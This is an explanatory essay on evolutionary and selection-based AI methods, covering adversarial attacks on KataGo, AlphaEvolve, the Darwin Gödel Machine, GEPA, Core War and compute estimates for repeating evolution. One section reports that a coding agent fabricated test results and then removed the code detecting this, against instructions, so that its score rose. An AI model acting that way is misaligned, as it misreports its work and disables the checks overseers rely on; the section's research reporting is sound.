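Self-play can produce a strong player that still has serious weaknesses. KataGo, one of the best Go programs, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack by a network trained only to beat KataGo, much like one of AlphaStar's main exploiters. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones.

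The attack won more than 97 percent of games against a version of KataGo that used enough search to play at a superhuman level. It could still win when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to use the attack without a computer's help and beat several other superhuman programs as well. Yet human amateurs can easily beat the attacking network. Because KataGo beats those amateurs, the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

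KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65 percent of games against the version from December 2023. The developer then added positions from the new attacks too. Another attacker, which built a larger and longer ring, won 56 percent of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

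The defences therefore made attacks less reliable but did not remove the weakness. The researchers also tried a small league, in which they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender, and a different kind of network. Newly trained attackers beat both. Most successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which people find easy to deal with. The defender had apparently learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general idea.

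An attacker of this kind needs to play many games against a fixed copy of its target. A developer can make such attacks harder by never letting anyone else run the program, but secrecy is not complete protection, because the same trick has worked against several programs.

### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

The reinforcement-learning agent mentioned in the last section, which beat an F-16 pilot, came from the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final in August 2020. Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s and could use only guns. The winner, from the company Heron Systems, then beat the pilot 5–0.

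The simulator made the task easier by giving the agents the opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from imperfect sensors. Heron's agent was also very good at firing during head-on passes, which pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. A simulated collision does no real damage, so an agent will take such chances unless the score discourages them. ALPHA's designers had subtracted points for exposure to danger, which produced a cautious style.

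DARPA moved the research to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. AI agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, it flew dogfights over California against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, coming within 2,000 feet of it. Safety pilots on board the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights. When DARPA announced the flights in April 2024, it did not say which side had won.

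The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software over 21 test flights, which suggests that much work remains after success in a simulator. DARPA has since started a programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which focuses on combat between groups of aircraft too far apart to see each other, where sensors, deception and coordination matter more than fast turns.

None of these trials tested the agents against an opponent who had time to study them. The pilot in 2020 had five short fights, whereas the capture-the-flag testers needed six hours to find a way to win. In a war, an enemy could record many encounters, or capture the software and train an attacker against it.

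## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

Random changes work for a network's weights but rarely for code. If a program contains the rule "retreat if ammunition < 3", changing a random character will probably stop it from running, and almost no random change will add a useful new rule. A language model can read the program and a record of its games, find that the program lost most of them after retreating into a corner, and add a check for walls. The breeder still has to test the new version, because the diagnosis may be wrong, but the change is much more likely to be worth testing than a random one.

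Unlike random mutation, a language model can draw on what it has learned from human-written code about what sensible programs look like. It can also learn from the details of each trial. A win or a loss supplies at most one bit of information, but a record of the whole game may contain thousands, some of which the model can use. The method still depends on gradient training, because that is how the language model learned to write code.

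*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much a search can gain from better mutations. Google DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, used small language models that were given little besides previous solutions, and it needed millions of proposed programs. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models, gives them more feedback and needs only thousands. The two systems differ in other ways too, so better mutations may not account for the whole difference.

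### The AlphaEvolve loop

To start AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a program that runs, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. The first program can be very crude. A database stores the programs tried so far and their scores.

AlphaEvolve begins each cycle by drawing one program from its database as a parent and several others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage of the existing code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and scores the new program, usually on easy tests first so that it can drop bad versions using little computation. Promising programs go into the database, where they can become parents.

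If AlphaEvolve bred only from the highest scorers, the database would soon fill with near-copies. It therefore uses ideas from two older methods. One keeps several populations, called islands, that evolve mostly apart. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into cells by some property, such as their length, and keeps the best one in each cell. A long program then competes only with other long programs, and an unusual design has time to improve.

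AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four tables of numbers, including complex numbers, with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles four-by-four tables with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found its method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. The initial program used gradients, and selection made it work better through 15 mutations that improved its settings, its starting values and the way it measured errors.

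Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer for about 75 percent of them and found a better one for about 20 percent. At Google, it found a better way to schedule work in data centres and sped up the training of the language model it runs on.

Tamulevičius, a software engineer at Google, has since announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available to the company's cloud customers. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to code that computes with encrypted data on Google's own chips.

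### Agents that rewrite their own code

In AlphaEvolve, the language model that writes the mutations is separate from the programs that evolve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed that separation in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They bred coding agents, which write and fix software, and had each parent write the changes that produced its child. An agent that becomes better at programming should also become better at improving itself.

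Only the scaffold evolved, while the language model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stayed the same. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each cycle, another language model read the records of a parent's failed tasks and suggested a new feature, which the parent then added to its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, as about half of the new agents did.

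The archive kept every working agent, including those that scored worse than their parents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solved and $n$ is the number of working children it already had. An agent that solved half of its tasks and had four children would get 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solved only 30 percent but had no children would get 0.12, so it would be slightly more likely to breed. The line that led to the best agent included two versions that were worse than their parents.

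After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 percent of its tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software bugs, while the first agent solved 20 percent. The best agent could view part of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task before choosing one. People had already built agents with such features, and an open-source agent designed by people scored 51 percent on the same tasks.

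Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| First agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, latest agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

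The archive seems to have mattered most. Letting agents rewrite themselves added about 10 points compared with having the first agent write every change. But a full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-rewriting or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra spending.

Some of the improvement is also luck, because the Polyglot scores in the table come from only 50 tasks. The best agent solved 38 percent of those, but 30.7 percent of the whole benchmark. The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 percent of that benchmark's tasks, compared with 19 percent for the first agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the scores of two Claude models by little more than one point each.

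The agents could change their own code but not the rules for choosing parents, so this was still a breeder scenario. Later systems have opened more of the process to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

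### The agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also used their system to select against a fault. Given a very long prompt, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. It might report that six tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers' code inserted markers into the record whenever an agent really used a tool, so markers in text the model had written itself showed that it was imitating a tool's output. Agents scored up to 2 points, depending on how well they avoided this.

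One agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. It still invented results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Another agent scored 1.67 through real improvements, so selection based only on scores would have favoured the agent that disabled the check.

The agents could not see the checking code in this case, and gaming was more common when it was visible to them. A comment in the offending edit described it as a switch to a "structured format", so the model may only have been tidying up. Selection would favour the edit whether or not the model meant to game the check, because the score does not depend on intent.

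### Evolving the instructions

Language models can also rewrite prompts, which are easier to change than code because a slightly clumsy prompt still works. *GEPA* (2025) describes a method in which a language model reads the full records of several attempts at a task, works out what went wrong and proposes a new prompt. For example, if a model keeps missing negative solutions to equations, the new prompt might include an instruction to check for them.

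GEPA can breed from prompts with lower average scores as well as from the one with the highest. Suppose one prompt solves eight of ten practice problems, and another solves only three, including the two the first one misses. GEPA would keep both, because each solves problems the other misses, and it could then combine their instructions. This resembles crossover, but a language model can merge two sets of instructions much more sensibly than a program can splice the weights of two unrelated networks.

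The paper compares GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method discussed earlier, which had 24,000 attempts. GEPA learned much more from each attempt and scored clearly higher. It also beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser, by more than 10 percent.

Counting attempts leaves out some of the computation GEPA uses, however, because a model also reads and discusses them. GRPO's scores also depend heavily on its settings. A prompt can only draw out what a model can already do. Within that limit, learning from a few attempts would be very useful for long war games.

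### Programs that fight for memory

AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and GEPA all work towards a fixed goal, whereas Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve programs that fight each other. The programs compete in Core War, a game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory. The memory is a ring of about 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and the warriors take turns executing them. A warrior can overwrite its opponent's code, and a process that executes a DAT instruction terminates. Some warriors scatter DATs through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for their opponent's code before attacking.

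Earlier projects evolved warriors with random mutations, but most worked well only when the memory was small. Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini a short manual for the game's language and asked it to write new warriors or improve existing ones. They used MAP-Elites to sort warriors into cells by how much memory they covered and how many processes they started. The results were clearly worse when they put all the warriors in a single cell, so that every warrior competed with every other.

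Fitness rewarded both surviving and killing. At every moment, the warriors still alive shared a fixed number of points equally. If one of two warriors dies halfway through a battle, the survivor ends with 1.5 points and the loser with 0.5.

In the first experiment, each run evolved a warrior for 1,000 steps against one of 294 warriors that people had written. A warrior that the model wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7 percent of the human-written warriors on average. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1 percent and beat or drew with 96.3 percent. But most were specialists, much like Axelrod's first-move defectors, and an individual evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9 percent.

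In the second experiment, the target changed after every round. Each new warrior had to beat earlier winners, either only the latest or up to ten of them. Kumar and colleagues ran this from 96 different starting warriors and tested the evolved warriors against 317 human warriors that had played no part in the evolution. On average, warriors from later rounds did better against them. One of the strongest beat about 80 percent of the human warriors. Training against ten past winners instead of one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77 percent.

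Warriors from separate runs gradually became more alike in which human opponents they beat, but their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs, but it suggests that Core War favours a general style of play that a program can achieve in many ways. The best warriors tended to start many processes, because an enemy has to stop all of them. Behaviour also changed more slowly in later rounds, partly because each new opponent was a smaller share of the total.

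This is good evidence that selection with a language model can produce tactics that work against new opponents. Core War is closer to hacking than draughts is, since a warrior wins by corrupting another program. The warriors are still harmless, because their code runs only in the simulator. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the same method could search for real security flaws and defences, but they did not test this.

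### Evolving the way players learn

Selection can also act on players' learning rules. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with AlphaEvolve, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the code of two established methods.

One is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which a player tracks how much better each alternative would have done. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses a point to paper. Paper would have drawn, 1 point better, and scissors would have won, 2 points better. A simple version would next play scissors two-thirds of the time and paper one-third. The other, PSRO, builds a population by repeatedly training a new player against a mixture of the existing ones.

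Each rewritten algorithm learns to play a set of small test games, and its fitness depends on the exploitability of the resulting strategy, which is how much a perfect opponent could gain against it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock 50 percent of the time, paper 30 percent and scissors 20 percent loses an average of 0.3 points per game to an opponent who always plays paper. A player who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of zero.

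A score like this avoids the problem of relative win rates because it does not depend on which opponents are in the population. It is practical only in games small enough for a computer to find the best reply, and an algorithm that does well in small games may not work as well in a large one.

Others have used language models to write the players directly. Kumar and colleagues cite Foundation Model Self-Play, in which models wrote strategies for games including a chase between a pursuer and an evader. They also cite a project that used PSRO to improve draughts-playing programs.

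### What the method needs

All of these systems need an automatic score. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, because AlphaEvolve has to test thousands of programs. A simulated battle can supply the score if the simulator is accurate enough.

People still decide what the automated search looks for, and working out how to score candidates can take them a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which rewards led to valid solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) also says that the user typically supplies the evaluator.

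The choice of language model also matters, but more in some settings than in others. AlphaEvolve worked better with stronger models. In Core War, preliminary tests with larger models showed no significant improvement, perhaps because few models have been trained on much code in the game's programming language.

Testing can cost far more than writing the mutations. Each new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $275 on SWE-bench, and testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, can run 25 to 40 generations for a dollar on mathematics problems that a computer checks almost instantly. The cost of a contest against many opponents would usually fall between these, depending mainly on how long each game takes and whether the players call a language model at every move.

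### Would asking again do just as well?

The simplest alternative to evolution is to ask the model for many programs and keep the best. This is a single generation of selection, with no inheritance. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared this random sampling with full evolutionary systems at equal cost. They also tested sequential sampling, in which the model is shown randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully and asked for more. Later programs can build on earlier ones, but scores are used only for the final choice, so comparing this method with evolution directly tests what selecting the parents adds.

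| Task | Budget | Evolutionary system | Random sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Optimisation problems | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Building on earlier programs clearly helped in the machine-learning competitions, where random sampling did badly. But choosing parents by their scores gave no consistent advantage on any of the tasks. The result is more credible because Risi works at Sakana AI, the company that developed ShinkaEvolve. However, ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematics problem, so chance may have affected some of the comparisons.

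How people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. On one mathematics problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the comparison improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, ShinkaEvolve and both kinds of sampling reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with it, but in only one of three without it.

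Other open-source systems may do somewhat better than ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports beating both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on 6 of 9 problems with matched budgets. *TurboEvolve* (2026) asks the model for several different programs at once, because asking for one rewrite at a time often produces near-duplicates. This changes how the model generates variants, so plain sampling could use it too.

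AlphaEvolve did better than sequential sampling on five of the nine mathematics problems, sometimes by a wide margin. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 and sequential sampling only 438. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap does not show how much selection contributed.

Gideoni and colleagues' results also raise doubts about evolved agents. They used ShinkaEvolve, another evolutionary system called ADAS, and random sampling to design scaffolds for competition mathematics. All three methods chose scaffolds that did well on the practice problems but scored more than 10 points lower on new ones. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer worked better. Much of the problem was luck in small tests, and retesting the leading candidates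 helped random sampling find a scaffold about as good as a ten-answer vote. The Darwin Gödel Machine also retested its best agents on SWE-bench, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with random sampling at equal cost.

None of these equal-budget comparisons involved an opponent that adapts. In Core War, Kumar and colleagues did compare evolution with taking the best of eight attempts. Evolution beat 89.1 percent of the human warriors and the best of eight beat 22.1 percent, but each evolutionary run had 1,000 steps. A fair test would have the model write 1,000 warriors from scratch for each opponent and keep the best.

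## Does selection reach capabilities that gradient training does not?

Four arguments support the idea that selection can reach abilities that gradient training misses. A score can mislead any method that only tries to raise it. Some parts of an AI system have no gradient to follow. Evolved networks may have a better internal structure. Biological evolution, which works by selection, produced human strategists. All four arguments are partly right, but they support a weaker conclusion than people sometimes draw.

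### When a better score leads to a dead end

Researchers call a problem deceptive when the route to the goal first makes the score worse. Suppose a breeder scores armies in a war game by how close they get to the enemy capital. An army that turns back to fetch siege guns scores badly, so the breeder discards it before it can use them.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested what happens when selection takes no account of the goal. They evolved small networks to drive a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors for nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. The evolutionary method, NEAT, changes a network's weights and adds neurons and connections. In the ordinary version, fitness depended on how close the robot was to the goal when time ran out. The hard maze had dead ends that ran towards the goal, while the correct route led through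 places that scored much worse.

In the other version, novelty search, a robot bred if it finished somewhere new. The program compared its finishing position with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that had been unusual in their time. The novelty of a robot $x$ was

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest finishing positions and dist is the squared distance. With $k=3$, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of about 5. One that stops in an empty corridor, 10, 10 and 20 units from its neighbours, has a novelty of 200, even if it is much further from the goal. Once robots have filled the dead ends, stopping there earns almost nothing, and the search has to move on.

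Lehman and Stanley also tried choosing parents at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Runs per method | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not reported |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the goal worked no better than ignoring the score. Even in the medium maze, rewarding closeness took about three times as many trials as novelty search. But novelty search failed almost completely when the robots could leave the maze, because they could keep reaching new places by wandering outside.

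War games have a lot of open space of this kind because a player can lose in countless new ways. Novelty search therefore depends on a description of behaviour that ignores most of them. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it finished, which suits a maze well. Novelty search still worked with a longer description that recorded the robot's position at 200 moments instead of one.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims more generally that the more ambitious a goal is, the less its score helps a search find it. That seems plausible for goals such as winning a war, where the early steps look nothing like the result, but a maze experiment is weak evidence for it. The experiment also included no gradient-trained robots. It compared three ways of choosing parents within the same evolutionary method, so it shows that optimising for a score can fail even when the method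 is selection.

### Keeping many kinds of good player

Novelty search does not reward doing a task well, while quality-diversity methods look for many different behaviours and a good example of each. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced the best known of these methods, MAP-Elites, which keeps the best variant in each cell. AlphaEvolve and the Core War experiments both used some form of it.

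In a war game, the cells might depend on how early a player attacks and how much it spends on scouting. Dividing each measure into ten steps would give a grid of 100 cells.

A player that attacks late and scouts heavily can therefore survive even if early attackers win more games. One of its descendants may attack early and use the inherited scouting to beat the best early attacker. A lineage can thus pass through styles of play that selection on wins alone would have discarded.

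The finished grid is also useful as a store of alternative behaviours. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* cites work in which a system starts from these alternatives when its usual behaviour stops working. A military planning system with a hundred good, distinct plans would be harder to counter than one with a single excellent plan, because an opponent who learned to beat one plan would then face another.

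The main drawback is the number of trials required. Mouret (2018) points out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs many, but argues that the best solutions in different cells often share many underlying features, and proposes using this to reduce the number. For example, an early attacker and a late attacker might both need the same way of judging whether they can win a battle.

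### Exploring with gradients

Gradient training can also encourage novelty, without selection. In reinforcement learning, a developer can add a bonus to the reward whenever the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation. If the bonus is $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit, the first visit to a room earns 1 point and the hundredth earns 0.1. Familiar places gradually become less rewarding, like the crowded dead ends in the maze.

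The standard test for exploration bonuses is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to avoid several hazards and fetch a key before scoring, so an agent that learns only from points has almost nothing to learn from. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent scored zero. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI reported that an agent with an exploration bonus had scored above the human average. That agent still learned through gradient training, but with a different reward.

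In 2017, researchers at Uber showed that ES can also follow novelty, by replacing the score in the ES formula with a measure of how unusual each altered network's behaviour was. Small steps towards novelty can take a network through behaviours it would never reach by small steps towards a higher score.

An agent trained with an exploration bonus may use up the bonus in one part of a game, move elsewhere, and forget how to return to where it was making progress. Go-Explore, which Lehman, Stanley and three others described in 2021, avoids this by storing promising situations in an archive, returning to one of them and exploring from there. In the version that could reset the game to a saved position, Go-Explore found routes by taking random actions, and gradient training then taught a network to repeat the best ones reliably.

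Selection methods can also use gradients, as in some later versions of MAP-Elites, which replace some random mutations with gradient steps. So although deception is a good reason to reward variety and keep old players, a developer can do both without giving up gradient training.

### Parts that have no gradient

A gradient measures how a small change would affect performance, but some changes cannot be made in small steps, such as adding a rule about retreating to a program or a connection between two neurons to a network. Selection can still test these changes because it needs only a score for the result, so NEAT can add the connection and AlphaEvolve can add the rule.

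Gradient training can often get around this by adjusting the probability of each choice. Suppose a system picks design A with probability $p$ and design B otherwise, and that A scores 10 points and B scores 20. The average score is

$$10p+20(1-p)=20-10p$$

This falls by 10 for each unit added to $p$, so the system should choose A less often. The calculation works even though neither design has a derivative. Reinforcement learning uses the same idea when an agent chooses between separate actions, and it can also train a network to choose the parts of a program. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) used reinforcement learning to discover new methods of multiplying matrices. AlphaEvolve later found its best-known result on the same kind of problem.

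In 2018, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google compared evolution with reinforcement learning by using each to design networks that recognise images. Evolution found good designs sooner on the same hardware, especially early in the search, but reinforcement learning eventually reached a similar accuracy. Both methods had to train each candidate design to find out how good it was, so reinforcement learning lost much of the usual advantage of gradients, which is that a single trial provides information about every weight.

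Some training rules have a gradient that a developer can calculate. Suppose a single weight starts at 1, its error is the weight squared, and training takes one step of size $\eta$. The slope of the error is 2, so the weight moves to $1-2\eta$ and the error becomes $(1-2\eta)^2$. Setting the derivative of this error with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives the best step size, 0.5. Over thousands of steps, though, the calculation takes a great deal of memory, and a tiny change to the rule early on can have huge effects later. Trying different rules may then work better, as it did for the capture-the-flag agents' internal rewards.

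Selection is therefore a sensible choice for structures and training rules, since it is often simpler to use and may be faster. These advantages do not mean that gradient-based methods cannot find the same designs.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can behave identically and still work very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares an evolved network with a gradient-trained one that produces almost exactly the same picture of a skull.

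The evolved network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents and received a new set of altered copies. A small network drew each picture by computing the colour of each point from its position and its distance from the centre. NEAT mutated the networks, and visitors could choose whichever pictures they found interesting.

Networks this small are unusually easy to inspect, because researchers can display every neuron's output as a picture too. One neuron might calculate $e^{-x^2}$, where $x$ is the distance to the right of the centre line. This gives 0.78 at half a unit on either side of the line. If later neurons get their left-right information only through this neuron, everything they draw will be symmetric.

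Symmetry appeared in the early layers of the evolved skull network and lasted through the later ones, and separate neurons handled features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink.

Kumar and colleagues then gave a network of the same layout random weights and used gradient training to make it copy the finished picture. The copy looked the same, but symmetry did not appear in the network until the output layer, after twelve layers of irregular patches. Changing the network's weights distorted the skull in meaningless ways. They call this a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network stores one idea in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changes to one feature disturb others.

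This could matter for strategy, because an agent that has learned once that armies should not outrun their supplies can apply the idea on any map, while one that has learned a separate version for each map may fail on a new one. The Go programs that learned to recognise particular ring attacks without learning the general idea seem to have had a similar problem, although nobody has shown that their internal structure was the cause.

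The evidence is very limited. Kumar and colleagues examined the skull and two other pictures, and none of the networks played a game or faced an opponent. They also looked for signs of the problem in large language models. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but got the total wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake, but we can't tell from its answers alone whether it had learned a general method of adding or had just been trained on more kinds of object.

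The two networks also differed in several ways at once. The evolved network grew from a simple one, people chose its ancestors, and nobody had set out to draw that skull, whereas the gradient-trained network started at full size and had a fixed target. Woolley and Stanley had earlier separated some of these factors in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, using NEAT to evolve networks towards particular Picbreeder pictures without people guiding the search. According to Kumar and colleagues, the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that they were fractured too.

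Searching without a target may therefore matter more than using selection. Selecting strategists for a high win rate sets a target, and coevolution changes the opponents but still rewards only winning. On this evidence, selecting for wins would probably not produce the tidy internal structure of the skull network.

The people choosing the pictures may also have mattered, since people tend to like symmetry and could have favoured pictures that were easy to vary. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images replace the people. The main aim of the rerun was to recreate the conditions of the original search, not the internal quality of the networks.

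### Teaching gradient training to be tidy

Later work suggests that gradient training can produce well-organised networks. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient training finds solutions built from reusable parts when the number of layers and the density of connections fall within a narrow range. The study covers only simple layered networks, and a developer would still have to find that range.

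Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. The group includes Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who were also among the researchers who described the problem in the first place. They added a second network that tries to compress the activity of the main one. For a picture of 256 by 256 points, each neuron in the main network produces 65,536 values. In one version of the method, the second network has to squeeze these into two numbers and then rebuild the original pattern. Regular patterns survive this much better than irregular ones. The main network trains to reduce

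$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{rebuild}}$$

where the first term is its error on the task, the second is the second network's error in rebuilding the patterns, and $\lambda$ sets how much tidiness counts. The researchers kept $\lambda$ at zero for the first 1,000 steps so that the main network could start learning the picture. They also updated the second network only on the parts it already rebuilt well, since otherwise it might learn to accommodate the mess.

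The method made the patterns in a network that drew a Picbreeder butterfly much more regular, although the researchers judged this by eye. They also tested it on a problem with a clear score, division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Networks often memorise the practice questions quickly and learn the general rule only much later. In a typical comparison, networks trained with the new method learned the rule in about a twelfth as many steps as those trained with the standard one. Each step requires extra work for the second network, so the saving in computation is smaller.

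Lehman and Stanley (2026) report in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* that tidily organised networks forget less when retrained. One of their tests used the function $|x|$, which is symmetric about zero. They built networks by hand that stored the symmetry once, so that changing one weight altered the slope on both sides. They then repeatedly trained these networks to change the slope and restore it, using examples only from the right-hand side. The left-hand side stayed much closer to the original than it did in networks that had learned the function from random weights. Evolved picture networks showed the same advantage. The advantage depended on the new examples fitting the network's existing structure, and a large enough change could still break it.

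Lehman and Stanley also used a training loss to transfer the evolved networks' internal structure to new networks, which then forgot less. Gradient training can therefore copy a good structure when it has an example. Selection's contribution was to find that example first, with people doing the choosing.

### What it would cost to repeat biological evolution

Human evolution shows that selection can produce strategic intelligence, but leaves open whether gradient training can too. Repeating what evolution did may also take an enormous amount of computation.

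Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to develop transformative AI (TAI). The research organisation Epoch AI explains that her framework treats computing power as the main bottleneck to progress. One of her comparisons was the total computation performed by animals' nervous systems since neurons first evolved, which she put at about 10<sup>41</sup> operations (single additions or multiplications).

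Tiny worms called nematodes account for nearly all of this computation because there are so many of them. For example, 10<sup>21</sup> worms that each performed 10<sup>4</sup> operations per second for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, would perform 10<sup>41</sup> operations. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, gives 10<sup>45</sup> instead and does not explain the difference.

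The largest AI training run with a published estimate is much smaller. Epoch has put xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and has estimated that the computation used for leading models grows about fivefold a year. The gap to Cotra's figure is a factor of 2 × 10<sup>14</sup>. At fivefold growth, closing it would take

$$\frac{\log(2\times10^{14})}{\log 5}\approx 20\text{ years}$$

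Newer models may have used more computation, but developers rarely publish the amount. A run ten times as large would shorten the wait by only about a year and a half. The growth rate matters more, and the 2026 review uses a lower rate of 3.6, also based on Epoch's data.

| Cost of evolution (operations) | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 3.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>41</sup> | 20 years | 26 years |
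| 10<sup>45</sup> | 26 years | 33 years |

Nobody could pay for such growth for that long, so these numbers are not a forecast. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in 20 years. The final run would still cost about 200 billion times as much as today's largest run, far more than the world economy produces. Reaching that scale through falling prices alone would take much longer. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports an estimate by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that matching evolution's computation would take more than a century of Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

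More efficient training methods do not necessarily help either. The 2026 review finds that they have improved about threefold a year, much faster than Cotra expected. But the improvements are mostly to gradient training, and there is little reason to assume that they would reduce the compute needed to simulate a worm.

The estimate is not a strict upper bound on the computation needed, because evolution may have been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rare that is. Suppose it evolves on one suitable planet in a million. The inhabitants of that planet would see the same success in their past as if it evolved on all of them. Someone who repeated the process might then need a million attempts, or 10<sup>47</sup> operations, which would add nearly nine years at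 fivefold annual growth.

Other species provide some evidence about how lucky Earth was. Crows and octopuses both became good at solving problems, although their last common ancestor was probably a simple worm-like animal. This suggests that it is not extremely rare for such an animal to evolve into a clever one. But the last step to human intelligence could still be very unlikely, or the worm-like ancestor could have had an unusually promising nervous system. Cotra's figure also includes only the computation in nervous systems, while a simulation would have to model bodies and surroundings too.

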